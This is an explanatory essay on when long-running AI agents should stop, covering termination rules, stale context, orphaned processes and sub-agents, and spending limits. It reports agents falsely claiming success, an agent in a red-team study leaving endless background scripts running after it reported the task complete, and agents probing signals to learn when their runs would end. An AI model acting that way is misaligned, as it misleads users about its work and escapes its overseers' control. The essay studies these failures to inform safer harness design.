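# Lifecycle control for long-running AI agents: when they should stop, what keeps running, and actions taken on outdated context

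## What a long-running agent leaves running

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. Companies use agents to write and test code, process documents, answer customers and monitor live systems. Unlike a chat assistant, which only returns text, an agent can edit files, send messages, start programs and change the settings of a running service. Some of what it starts keeps running after the agent finishes. Lifecycle control means deciding when an agent and everything it has started should stop, and making sure they do.

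This was a small problem when most agents ran for minutes in front of the person who had started them, but runs have since become much longer. In May 2026 OpenAI opened a "goal mode" for its coding agent Codex to all users, saying that Codex would keep working towards a milestone "even across hours or days" (announcement reproduced by gihyo.jp, 2026). *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang et al., 2026) reports an 85.5-hour run in which an agent searched for ways to train a small language model in fewer steps. Cloudflare's developer guide *Long-running agents* covers agents that last for weeks or months and survive any number of restarts. Such an agent saves its state, shuts down after about two minutes without work, and starts again when it receives a web request or an email, or when a stored alarm goes off. It is shut down most of the time but can still have actions scheduled.

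### How an agent runs

A language model by itself turns text into text. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe the loop around it as repeatedly planning how to make progress, acting with the available tools, and observing the outcome. The software that runs this loop is called the harness. Anthropic describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), the harness chooses the text that reaches the model, executes actions, stores state and recovers from failures.

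*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes one cycle in detail. The harness combines standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this shell command". The harness executes any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle ends when the model returns a message without a tool call. In a worked example from Anthropic, a user asks an agent to fix some failing tests. On the first pass, the model runs the test suite and gets three failures. On the second, it reads two files, and on the third, it edits one of them and runs the tests again. On the fourth, it returns only text reporting that all tests now pass, which ends the loop.

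That stopping condition depends only on the form of the model's last output. It can hold even when the text is false or a program started by an earlier tool call is still running.

A session is one continuing run with its accumulated history. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that Claude Code saves each message, tool call and result to a file on the user's machine, so the user can close a session and reopen it later with the same history. The context is the part of this history that the model is given when it produces the next action. The context window is the maximum size of the context, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Claude Fable 5, for instance, has a window of a million tokens. A long run can fill even that, since every tool result adds to the context.

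When the window is nearly full, the harness performs compaction, which replaces the long history with a summary or a selection. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, point out that the model no longer sees whatever the summary leaves out, so its later actions can contradict the original conversation. The full transcript usually stays on disk, but rereading it at every step would be expensive. They estimate that summarising an 800,000-token history from scratch costs about $13 and takes at least 26 minutes for a single question. Harnesses therefore repeatedly summarise the previous summary. Tirmazi and colleagues also gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and told it that the only later questions would be whether a given item was on the list. After compaction, the error rate was close to that of random guessing. This is a harsh test, because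 a list of arbitrary items has no gist to preserve, and a summary should do better with the purpose of a task. The details of a request are still at some risk, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may disappear.

Some information outlasts the session by design. Many harnesses keep a memory file, where the agent writes notes for later use. Claude Code starts each session by loading the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory file, whichever comes first, so a fact the agent noted in March can be in its context in June.

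### What can outlast the session

A tool call can start something that continues after the call has returned. One example is a sub-agent, an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. It has its own context window, and in Claude Code the parent receives only its final response, not the steps it took. The parent doesn't have to wait for that response. In Prime Agent, the harness that Karten and colleagues built, the call that creates a sub-agent returns at once, and the result arrives later as a message. A daemon, a background program that does not depend on any open window, owns the sessions of both the parent and its sub-agents, so they keep running if the user disconnects.

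Shell commands start ordinary operating-system processes. *Quine* (Ke, 2026) builds agents from such processes and sorts what they hold by how long it lasts. Process memory, which includes the contents of the context window, is lost when the process exits. Environment variables (small named settings, often including access keys) are copied to each child process. Files remain after every process has exited. Child processes therefore keep their copies of the environment variables, including any access keys, after the agent exits.

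Whether background work survives depends on product details that few users will have in mind. An ordinary Claude Code session ends when its terminal window closes. A session that the user moves to the background runs under a separate supervisor process, uses the same stored credentials as the user's other sessions, and keeps running when the user detaches from it. According to Anthropic, if the session's own process stops or restarts, background shell commands and sub-agents carry over to the next process, but running monitors and shell commands started by sub-agents do not.

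Scheduled jobs vary even more. Closing the terminal stops the jobs that Claude Code schedules inside a session, unless the session is in the background. Reopening the session restores many of the jobs that have not expired. A cloud scheduled task doesn't belong to a session. It runs on Anthropic's servers even when the laptop is shut, and whatever it does through connected services appears under the user's name. Closing the terminal can therefore stop one job and leave another running, even if both have the same instructions and schedule. The user may not have set up either job by hand. OpenAI's *Automations*, a guide to recurring Codex jobs, suggests asking the agent in conversation for reminders while a deployment finishes.

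The remaining work is on other people's machines. An agent can put a message in a queue for another program to pick up an hour later. It can start a twenty-minute test run at an outside service and leave a web address for the service to call when the run is done, a pattern Cloudflare recommends. It can reserve something that a later step will purchase. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) use "carrier" for anything that can preserve, transmit or exercise an agent's authority. Their list includes child processes, credentials, timers, retry records and reservations.

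The agent can also lose track of what it has left running, because after a compaction the model has only a summary of its earlier context. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a project that turned mathematics into machine-checkable form. After each compaction, the project's harness gives the coordinating agent a list of the sub-agents and background computations still in progress, so that the agent continues them instead of launching them again.

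### Four lifetimes

A chat exchange has a natural end. The answer arrives, the model stops computing, and the assistant has no means of changing anything outside the conversation. If a fact in the answer goes out of date a week later, no harm follows until a person relies on it. Because one event seems to close everything, people have had little reason to notice that four different things end there:

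- the task, which lasts as long as somebody still wants the result;
- the execution, which lasts as long as some process is running for the task;
- the authority, which lasts as long as the agent, or something it started, can still cause a change outside;
- the context, which lasts as long as the information before the model is correct.

With a long-running agent, any of them can end while the other three continue.

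*AgentEvolver* (2026), which describes a runtime for agents, distinguishes between answering a task successfully and releasing resources, because a process can still own work after the task is finished. Its processes therefore have separate states for waiting and for having exited. A session can also end before the work is done. In the run history of Anthropic's scheduled tasks, "succeeded" means that the session ended without a reported failure, so a run with that status may still have left the work undone.

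An agent can stop running while someone still wants its result. Cloudflare's platform may shut an agent down at any moment, for a crash or a software update, which erases its in-memory timers and open network calls. Its stored schedules survive and wake it again. Zhu and Wang point out that a credential or a timed trigger can still produce an effect when no process is running. An empty process list is therefore weak evidence that nothing more will happen.

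Authority can also run out early. If a token expires after 24 hours and the job needs 30, the process keeps running and the result is still wanted, but requests in the last six hours fail. A subtler problem arises when an agent remembers a permission it no longer has. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) says that remembering a past approval must not authorise a later action. A note that "the operator approved this" is part of the agent's context and doesn't establish that the agent still has authority to act.

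Context is the easiest of the four to lose without noticing, because no process exits and no request fails. If a user switches to another branch (a parallel version of the code) during a Claude Code session, the agent has the new branch's files to work on, but the conversation history still describes the old ones. Such leftovers are usually called stale context, which is information that was correct when the agent received it but no longer is when the agent acts on it.

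### The release monitor

An invented but ordinary case combines the four. Anthropic lists a similar use for scheduled tasks, in which the agent checks a new deployment for errors and only reports its verdict.

At 09:00 an operator asks an agent to watch release 41 of a web service until noon, and to roll it back if more than 2% of requests fail. The agent starts a shell process that monitors the error rate, a sub-agent that reads the logs, and a job on the company's scheduler that checks that rate every ten minutes and can order the rollback. All three use an access token valid for 24 hours. At 11:00 the operator ships release 42 by hand and closes the session. At 13:00 a spike in traffic pushes the error rate to 2.5%. The scheduled job is still running and rolls the service back to release 40, the version before the one it was set up to watch.

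| Time | Task | Execution | Authority | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Operator wants release 41 watched until noon | Session, monitor, sub-agent and job | Token valid | Correct: release 41 is live |
| 11:00 | Over, since release 42 has replaced 41 | Session closed; job continues | Token valid | Wrong: the job's instructions still name 41 |
| 12:00 | Past its deadline as well | Job continues | Token valid | Wrong |
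| 13:00 | Over | Job orders the rollback | Deployment system accepts the token | Wrong |
| 09:00 next day | Over | Job still runs every ten minutes | Token expires | Wrong |

No component failed. The error rate really was 2.5%, the token was genuine, and the deployment system carried out an authorised command. If the operator restores release 42 at 13:05 and the spike continues, the 13:10 run will remove it again. Rewinding the agent's session would not help; the snapshots Anthropic describes, for example, restore only files and cannot reverse an action on a remote system.

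The 13:00 rollback happened only because four faults coincided. The job had no end time, because the scheduler received the ten-minute interval but not the "until noon" from the conversation. The job also outlived its session, so the part of the work that could change the service kept running after the operator closed the window. The token was still valid two hours after anyone needed it. Finally, the job's instructions contained outdated release information, with 41 as the version on trial and 40 as the safe one to restore. If the job had been given the correct release number, it would have found no release 41 to withdraw.

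## Termination rules: deciding when a task is over

The scheduled job that rolled back the wrong release never received its "until noon" deadline. A deadline like this is a termination rule, a condition that ends a run when it becomes true, whether or not the work succeeded.

Most runs have several rules at once. The model may report that it has finished, or an outside test may pass. A budget of turns, tokens, money or time may run out. Progress may stall, or a person may stop the run. Each condition has a time at which it first becomes true, and that time is infinite if it never does. The run ends at the earliest of them:

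end of run = min(report, test, budget, stall, person)

Runaway work occurs only when all five terms of this minimum are infinite, so a single finite term prevents it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) accordingly recommends that a production loop have several independent exits. Its list also includes fatal errors that retrying can't fix, such as missing credentials, and it counts only a verified goal as success. It puts the usual cap at 20 to 50 steps, which is far too low for a run of several days.

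| Rule | What it detects | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The model reports completion | The model's judgement that nothing is left to do | The judgement is wrong, or the work is finished and the signal never comes |
| An outside test passes | A measurable property of the result | The test covers only part of the request, or can never pass |
| A budget runs out | Turns, tokens, money or time used | It cuts off sound work, or counts only some of what is running |
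| Progress stalls | Repeated output or a flat measurement | Waiting looks like being stuck, and varied repetition looks like progress |
| A person stops the run | Whatever that person notices | Nobody is watching, or the stop doesn't reach all of the work |

The rollback job had only the last of these rules. The operator could have deleted the job at any time, but had little reason to remember that it existed.

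### Stopping and succeeding

A run can stop too early or too late. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), which classifies agent failures, defines premature termination as stopping before the required end conditions hold, and a termination miss as any further reasoning or tool use after the agent has produced its final answer. If the user has asked for something impossible, the task has no point of completion, and the best outcome is for the agent to stop soon and report the failure.

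An agent can also stop at a sensible moment without having succeeded. *CodeActionBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents control robots by writing code, records stopping and success separately. The agent calls a "done" function when the task is complete or when it cannot proceed, and states in the call whether it succeeded. A hidden verifier then checks the result. Each of three agent configurations made 75 attempts. The best one failed 20 times and claimed success in 3 of those failures. The other two claimed success in 13 of 38 failures and 11 of 41.

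A user who receives a success report needs to know how often such reports are false. Based on the same counts, about 5% were false for the best configuration and 27% for each of the others. The agents rarely failed to recognise a real success, so most of their errors were false reports of success.

Current models differ in how they end failed runs. In robot tasks from *ICLWorld* (2026), GPT-6 Astra gave up in 76% of its failed runs and wrongly declared the task done in 24%, while Claude Opus 5.5 gave up in 44% and wrongly declared it done in 56%. The models themselves decided when to stop in nearly all failed runs, since the step limit ended at most 4% for any of the six models tested. *ICLWorld* attributes the false declarations to misreading the final state in camera images. Coding agents can rerun a test suite instead of judging an image, so these rates may not apply to software work.

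An outside test removes the model's judgement from the decision, but somebody still has to choose what the test measures and when. *RobotWorld* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 was placing a white mug. After observing step 340, it asked for 15 more steps to release its grip. The simulator's success check passed at step 341 and ended the episode immediately, without a final observation. That check is enough if the mug only has to be in place at one instant. Other tasks in the benchmark require an object to stay stable, so the controller has to keep working after the scene first looks right. Similarly, one correct response from a web service after a deployment doesn't show that the service is stable.

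Some models stop early out of what looks like caution. *Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (2025) had a language model propose changes to make program loops run faster and gave it a command to stop when it saw nothing more worth trying. The model often issued the command too soon, either after one large speedup or after several failed attempts. The harness could override the command by prompting the model to continue, in which case a fixed iteration limit ensured that the run eventually ended.

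Agents can also fail in the opposite way, by finishing a task without reporting it. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) examined agents that act in simulated environments and must explicitly report completion. One open model, InternVL3.5-38B, reached the goal in 399 episodes but never reported it in 201 of them. After reaching the goal, it mostly continued navigating. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to report completion in only four episodes, so this failure depends heavily on the model.

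In 2025, multi-agent systems also had trouble stopping at the right time. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied seven frameworks and sorted the failures in 1,642 execution records into 14 types. Agents being unaware that they should terminate accounted for 12.4% of the failures, and repeated steps for another 15.7%. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) lists premature termination at 6.2%. The 14 percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of the failures found, not of all runs.

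Those figures describe systems that newer models have overtaken, and the later measurements use different denominators. *Are We There Yet?* (2026) tested agents that operate desktop programs for blind users. Of 2,148 attempts that got only part of the way, 410 (19.1%) showed a termination failure. These failures include stopping too early, continuing without effect, and repeating an action that no longer helped. With GPT-5, the share was 17.6%. We can't tell from these numbers whether the problem has grown or shrunk since 2025, but termination failures still occurred.

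### Why agents overrun

In one of the desktop traces, an agent asked to work in Excel created a new sheet, which finished that part of the job. It then kept pressing the new-sheet control instead of emitting the "done" output that the harness was waiting for, and the unwanted sheets damaged a result that had been correct.

An agent's statement that it is done has an effect only if some mechanism acts on it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave several agents email accounts, a shared chat server, shell access and a scheduler, and for two weeks in February 2026 let twenty researchers try to make them misbehave. Under pressure from one researcher, an agent called Ash announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times. It kept responding whenever somebody new addressed it, because each incoming message triggered another turn and Ash had no way to turn that off,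 a problem that a better model would also have had.

Verification is another source of extra work. A harness that retries every output that fails a check will loop until the check passes, and some checks can never pass. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang et al., 2026) found this problem in LiteRAG, an open-source project whose planner asks a model for a plan. If the planner can't parse the answer, it discards the error and asks again. It also asks again if a later step rejects the plan. The code has no limit on retries, time or tokens, so the planner would keep asking a model that keeps producing malformed plans.

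Some requests don't say when they end. Shapira and colleagues told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate. It answered the same emails repeatedly because the instruction didn't define when an email had been dealt with. The researchers first told it to devise its own way of tracking replies and eventually restricted it to unread messages. Requests like "watch this", "keep an eye on" and "let me know if" also don't say when to stop. A person would usually infer that such a request lapses when the release, meeting or week it concerns is over.

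Training may also contribute. If the reward depends only on whether the task eventually succeeds, extra attempts carry no penalty, so training could favour models that keep trying. This mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The nearest published example is Timely Machine, a method that rewards models for using all of a time budget. Its budgets are only seconds long, and it doesn't show that such rewards make an agent run past its limit.

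### Case study 4 of *Agents of Chaos*

The fourth case study by Shapira and colleagues shows several of these causes in the same pair of agents. It began when two agents appeared to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took one down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tried to produce a real loop with Ash and a second agent, Flux. Both ran on Kimi K2.5, which Kimi K3 has since superseded.

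In the first attempt, a researcher who did not own Ash asked it to look for recently modified files and to keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash found one such file, checked at increasing intervals for about three minutes, then declared the file system stable and stopped. The request included a termination rule, and Ash applied it sensibly.

The second attempt removed that way out. The researcher asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and also to monitor that file for staleness, so that each check would change the file being checked. Ash started two infinite loops as background shell scripts, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and said the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to kill later. But it left the two scripts running and offered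 to build a more scalable version.

The model finished, reported completion and returned control, so by the usual measure this was a short, successful run. Someone watching only Ash's own loop would have seen nothing wrong, because the part with no set end was now running in ordinary processes outside that loop.

In the third attempt, the researcher asked Ash to contact Flux and compare notes on their projects. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code in public to compare the two. Ash correctly identified the mistake but did not intervene. After about six minutes, Flux worked out what had happened and ended the exchange.

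In the fourth attempt, a mutual relay, the researcher told each agent to respond to the other's messages with its thoughts and a follow-up question, so every reply required another. The agents discussed coordination, designed a protocol for it and wrote the protocol up as a reusable skill. Flux also created a cron job, a task that runs on a schedule, to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

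Accounts differ on how long the relay lasted. The paper's preprint reports at least nine days and about 60,000 tokens before the owner stepped in, and secondary accounts repeat those numbers. The web version reports about one hour on 8 February, after which the agents stopped their relay jobs themselves. The project's summary page (Shapira, 2026, *Agents of Chaos*) also gives one hour.

The one-hour figure is better supported. The web version links its account to session logs, and the logs for this case are from 8 February. An email on the summary page, dated 22 February, describes a plan to have Claude Code check the case studies against the logs for accuracy. The longer figure is also odd, because 60,000 tokens over nine days is fewer than 300 an hour, which is very little for two agents told to answer every message. Nine days after 8 February is 17 February, which the summary page gives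 as the end of the study, so the preprint's figure may run to the end of the study instead of the end of the conversation. This is a guess, because the web version does not explain the change.

The correction makes the relay less alarming and reverses one detail, because the agents ended the exchange without their owner. It does not affect the second attempt, where the scripts had no end. The web version also does not make clear whether Flux's indefinite polling job was among those the agents stopped.

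### Models have no clock

A deadline in a prompt works as a termination rule only if the model can detect when the deadline has arrived. As *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) explains, a model observes tokens but cannot directly perceive the time that passes while it generates them. The same number of tokens can take very different amounts of time on different hardware. An agent can compensate by calling a clock, if it does so at the right moments. In tests from *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025), agents given timestamps still misjudged when their information was old enough to need refreshing.

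Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *AgentTime*. They took 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, removed the time limits, and told agents to work "for a full" number of minutes or hours. Each agent tried each task at three requested durations, which ranged from one minute to 60 hours across the suite. The agents could check the time, but the official timer ran outside their containers, where they could not change it.

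| Agent | Within 5% of the request | Typical factor by which it missed | Increase in runtime when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 1.18 | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 1.77 | 5.0 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 2.86 | 1.9 times |

The last column compares runs of the same task, and it explains most of the results in the other columns. Fable 5.1 mostly worked for as long as the task needed, regardless of the time requested. It usually ran over on the shortest requests, and on the longest it stopped early 89% of the time, at a median of 0.3 times the requested time. It kept closer to the requested time on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. On one optimisation problem, it worked for 3.6 minutes when asked for 10, 12 minutes when asked for 40, and 61 minutes when asked for 150. When Ofengenden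 and Andriushchenko ran the two companies' models in each other's harnesses, most of the gap between the models remained.

An agent can also use the allotted time without working throughout. Of the 158 reviewed Astra runs that could be classified, 14 explicitly slept after the agent appeared to have finished. This is a failure if the user wanted an hour of continued improvement, and checking the run's duration would not reveal it. If the user only wanted a result within an hour, the sleep is harmless, though it ties up a machine.

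These results also suggest that current coding agents nearly always stop on their own, at least on tasks with a stated duration, and that their common error is stopping at the wrong time. The only outside limit was a hidden cutoff at twice the longest duration requested for each task, and only 41 of 1,991 runs, about 2%, reached it. That rate would still mean many such runs for a company that starts thousands a day.

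The timer for a real deadline should run in the harness or the scheduler, outside the model. Giving the model a better sense of time also has a drawback, because an agent that can find out when it will be stopped can plan around it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation of agents that used an external signal to probe when their runs would end. The agents are believed to come from internal OpenAI runs.

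### Detecting loops

Some endless loops are visible in an agent's code before it runs. Hou and colleagues built a tool that reads the source of agent projects and reconstructs every path by which a step's output can lead back to that step. It checks whether the path can repeat something costly, such as a model call, or something that keeps growing, such as the message history. It then looks for a limit that covers the whole path. A path with no such limit is a potential infinite agentic loop.

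They ran the tool on 6,549 GitHub projects. It reported 74 loops, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. The most common patterns were unlimited retries (17 cases), unlimited repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no limit on turns (14). One affected project was a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returns an empty answer, the assistant's code adds a prompt for "a real output" and calls the model again, with no limit on retries.

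Forty-seven of 6,549 projects is under 1%. The true share is probably higher, since the tool deliberately ignores loops in which an agent keeps acting without making progress and the code gives no sign of it. A confirmed case means that reviewers agreed the code permits an endless loop, whether or not one has occurred.

The most useful idea in the study is the difference between an exit and a bound. In one project, the loop continues as long as the model's output includes another tool call. The loop has an exit and usually ends, but because that exit depends on the model's output, an unusual input can keep the loop going, so Hou and colleagues do not count it as a bound. Termination depended on the model in this way in 26 of the 68 cases.

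*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests two ways a harness can look for signs of stalled progress at run time. The harness can compare hashes, which are short fingerprints of the data, and stop if the last three outputs or file states are identical. It can also track a metric, such as the share of tests passed, and stop if the metric has not improved by a minimum amount over a set number of steps.

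If an ordinary deterministic program returns to exactly the same complete state, it will loop forever. Repetition does not prove this for an agent, because its history grows with every turn, the model's output is partly random, and the outside world may change between checks. A stall detector can therefore flag an agent that is working properly or miss one that is stuck. An agent polling a twenty-minute test run may look stalled because it repeatedly gets "still running", even though it is doing its job. Two agents that keep answering each other in slightly different words would pass a hash comparison every time, even if they achieved nothing.

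Stopping an agent too early seems to do moderate harm. *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* (2025) gave agents in simulated environments ways to exit when they were no longer making progress. The agents took far fewer steps and succeeded slightly less often. The study measures these two effects separately, as redundant steps saved and progress lost. Handing the task to a stronger agent after the exit gave better results within the same total number of steps. A stall rule therefore need not discard the work, because the harness can save the state and pass it to a person or another agent.

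### Spending limits and recursion

Most agent frameworks already let developers limit how many steps an agent takes. LangChain caps iterations, LangGraph caps recursion, and the OpenAI Agents SDK raises an error called MaxTurnsExceeded when a run uses up its turns. A distinct error like this is useful because it lets the program that started the run tell whether the agent succeeded or ran out of turns.

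A limit bounds only the loop it covers. Suppose an evaluator agent keeps rejecting a writer agent's drafts and sending them back. If the writer is capped at 20 turns per call, each call ends, but the evaluator can still make a thousand calls, for up to 20,000 turns. Hou and colleagues do not count an inner cap like this as a bound on the outer loop.

Agents that start other agents need a limit on the whole tree. If each agent may start at most *b* children, and the tree may go at most *d* levels below the first agent, the number of descendants is at most

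b + b² + … + b^d

If each agent can start five children and the tree can extend three levels below the first agent, it can contain 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 child agents. A fourth level would bring the total to 780. Neither the limit on children nor the limit on levels looks reckless to the person choosing it. If every agent in the three-level tree, including the first, has its own $2 spending limit, total spending can reach $312.

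The formula holds only if *b* counts all the children an agent ever starts. Many systems would more naturally limit how many run at once, which lets a parent keep replacing finished children indefinitely. The depth limit can also fail when an agent creates a scheduled job that starts a new agent, because the harness may treat the new agent as the top of a new tree and restart the depth count at zero.

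A shared budget avoids most of this arithmetic. The first agent receives a fixed budget, and everything it starts, including scheduled work, draws on it. The tree can then take any shape without exceeding that budget. But one wasteful branch can leave too little for the others, so a harness may also need individual limits within the shared one.

### The halting objection

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Agents can write and run arbitrary programs, so it may seem impossible in principle to guarantee that their work will end.

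The theorem rules out a universal test of whether an agent will ever finish its task, or of whether finished software meets its specification on every input. Particular cases are often easy to check. A proof checker can confirm a completed proof, and a test suite can confirm the behaviour it covers. But any rule of the form "stop when the task is complete" will, for some tasks, be wrong or never fire.

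A hard budget does not require predicting whether a run will end, so the theorem does not apply to it. If the budget is *B* units, every turn uses at least one, and nothing refills it, the run ends after at most *B* turns, even if nobody could have said beforehand whether it would have ended by itself. However, the budget will sometimes stop a run that was one turn from success. Turing's result implies that no rule can avoid this in general, because telling such a run apart from an endless one is undecidable.

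The guarantee depends on four conditions. The harness has to do the counting, since a model tracking its own usage may lose count or ignore the total. The agent must have no way to raise its own limit. Each turn must end, and a tool call that hangs uses no further turns or tokens, so the harness must also enforce a time limit on the call. Finally, the budget has to measure something that all of the work consumes. Ash's two shell scripts made no model calls, so they could have run forever without using any tokens.

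## Orphaned processes and sub-agents

An orphan is running work whose requester has ended, or can no longer control the work or use its result. Ash's two endless scripts were runaway work rather than orphans, because Ash was still running and could have ended them at any time. They would have become orphans if the owner had shut Ash down and left the scripts running.

An orphaned sub-agent may finish soon after its parent crashes. If it had thirty seconds left in a search, it wastes a few cents. Termination rules limit how long an orphan runs, but it can do damage well before reaching any limit. For example, if the user restarts the task after a crash, the old sub-agent and its replacement may edit the same files.

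A service meant to persist, such as a web server an agent sets up for its user, also outlives the session, and the operating system treats it like an orphan. Unlike an orphan, the server has someone who expects it to be running and knows how to find and stop it.

In operating systems, a zombie is a process that has exited but stays in the system's process list only because its parent hasn't yet read its exit status. Bug reports often use the word for any leftover process. A true zombie does no work and holds almost no memory, and killing it has no effect. Large numbers of zombies can still cause trouble because the process list has a limited size. In *Codex desktop app on macOS continuously creates zombie SkyComputerUseService processes*, a user describes a helper program that left one zombie after another while the app was idle. The logs included "Resource temporarily unavailable", an error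 that macOS can return when a user has too many processes.

### How work loses its requester

A crash is the simplest cause of orphaning. A crashed parent cannot stop its children, so any in other processes or on other machines keep running.

A parent can also finish before its sub-agents, since many harnesses let it start one without waiting for the answer. OpenClaw, an open-source harness, lets sub-agents continue when their parent completes normally or runs out of time, according to its *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*. A time limit on the parent therefore doesn't limit its sub-agents. OpenClaw tries to deliver the sub-agents' results to the parent's session, and a suspended delivery expires after seven days.

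Sometimes a person or program stops a parent agent but leaves its sub-agents running. In OpenClaw, typing /stop in the chat cancels the whole tree of sub-agents, but the ordinary abort call leaves them running unless it specifies a particular run.

The fourth cause is compaction, which can orphan a sub-agent while its parent is still running. The model may no longer have the sub-agent's name in its context, so it can't check on it or stop it. The tensor-network project's list of running work guards against this. In Prime Agent, by Karten and colleagues, the program environment outside the model's context keeps a stable reference to each sub-agent that still works after a compaction or restart. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often compaction loses a sub-agent.

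Records on disk can disappear too. *Take back what your agents leave behind* (Fazioli, 2026) describes background processes that Codex starts for each folder it works in. Deleting the folder before the session ends also deletes the information needed to shut those processes down. On one Mac, 28 such processes held 2.68 GB of memory, and 12 of the 14 process trees served folders that no longer existed. Fazioli makes a clean-up tool and so has an interest in the problem, but the tool is cautious in treating a process as an orphan only if its folder is known to be gone, never because of its age alone.

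Many reported leaks involve tool servers, which are helper programs that give an agent access to a browser, a database or some other tool. They usually follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard, and the harness often starts them as child processes. In the thread *MCP Process Leak / Orphaned Children on Restart*, Aniket_B used a script to count them in the code editor Cursor. At the start there were seven, all attached to the editor. After one restart there were seven orphans and seven new attached processes, and after the fifth there were 42 orphans. Seven per restart would give 35, so one restart may have gone uncounted. A reply in the thread calls the leak a known issue.

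Users of Codex report larger numbers. *The Subagent Resource Leak Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) collects three of their bug reports. The largest lists 1,319 zombies and 1,537 orphaned Node.js (JavaScript) processes, with about 37 GB in memory and another 40 GB swapped to disk. If the zombies were strictly zombies, meaning processes that had already exited, the Node.js processes held nearly all of that, at about 24 MB of memory each. Another report describes 791 leftover processes using 13.5 GB, and the third describes 213 pairs of processes using 13.6 GB.

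Orphaned processes that use little memory can go unnoticed for a long time. In Google's coding tool Antigravity, most of the orphaned tool servers used only 2 or 3 MB each, according to *All MCP server processes are orphaned after conversation ends*. A user noticed the problem because each database server left running used about 65 MB.

In *Completed Agent terminal tasks remain Running and leave uncancellable high-CPU log processes*, an Antigravity user describes test runs that printed their final results but stayed marked as running. The stop button had no visible effect, and leftover processes kept using the processor. The same thing happened with two Gemini models and one Claude model, which suggests the fault is in the harness and a better model would probably not fix it.

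These reports show that the fault occurs in products from several companies. They provide little evidence of how often it occurs, because users whose agents clean up properly have no reason to post.

### What the operating system does

On Unix-like systems such as Linux and macOS, every process except the first has a parent. When a process exits, the operating system lets its children keep running and gives them a new parent, usually process number 1. The new parent's main role for these children is to read their exit statuses. It has no record of their task and does not check whether anyone still wants the result.

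According to a reply in *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes*, when Cursor ran on WSL, which runs Linux inside Windows, a security wrapper around the agent's commands could hang while starting. The agent then tried again, and nothing cleaned up the earlier attempt. The abandoned commands became children of process 1, and some had been running for 19 to 25 hours. The suggested workaround was to switch off the wrapper, which also removed its protection.

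Stopping a command's process does not necessarily stop the other processes it started. To stop them all, a harness can put the command in a process group, which its children join by default, and send the stop signal to the group. This works for ordinary commands, but any child can leave by forming its own group, and programs designed to run in the background often do.

A container isolates a set of processes from the rest of the machine. It is a firmer boundary than a process group because a child process cannot leave it just by forming a new group. When the first process in a typical Linux container ends, the operating system kills all the others inside it. Destroying the container may also destroy unsaved files, and it does not stop scheduled jobs or sub-agents that run elsewhere.

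The agents in Ke's Quine are operating-system processes, so standard tools can stop them or limit their resources without help from the harness. Quine's description lists child processes among the resources an agent releases on exit. On a standard Unix system, these child processes keep running after the agent exits, so Quine would still need to stop them.

Other harnesses, such as Hermes from Nous Research, run sub-agents as threads within a single process, so the sub-agents stop when that process exits. However, a shell command that a sub-agent started is a separate process and may keep running unless the harness stops it.

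Tool servers can also be orphaned while the program that started them is still running. In *STDIO MCP Servers (Docker cmd) per sub-agent never release*, a user reports that Codex starts a set of tool servers for every sub-agent and keeps them all until Codex exits. Long sessions accumulated dozens of servers, perhaps a hundred. These servers were orphans in the sense used here because their sub-agents had finished. But a search for processes that now belong to process number 1 could miss them, because Codex was still running.

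### Nelson's four remedies

Programmers dealt with orphans long before language-model agents existed. In a remote procedure call, a program on one machine runs a procedure on another and waits for the answer. *Remote Procedure Call* (Nelson, 1981) explains that if the calling machine crashes while it waits, the procedure keeps running. After the machine recovers, it may repeat the call, so that two copies run at once and interfere with each other. Nelson used Butler Lampson's word "orphan" for any call with an ancestor on a crashed machine, and described four ways to get rid of orphans.

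With *extermination*, each machine keeps a list, on crash-proof storage, of the machines it calls, and adds each one before calling it. When it recovers from a crash, it orders every machine on the list to abort the work, and each of those passes the order on to any machine it called. This adds almost no overhead in normal operation, because a machine usually writes only one entry for each machine it calls. But if a machine on the list is down or unreachable, the recovering machine cannot determine whether its orphans are dead, and it may have to wait indefinitely.

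With *expiration*, every call carries a time limit, which all its descendants inherit. Each machine aborts any call that has passed its limit, which requires no messages and works even when the network is down. The machines' clocks must agree to within a known error. The main danger is setting the limit too short, which aborts calls that are still working properly.

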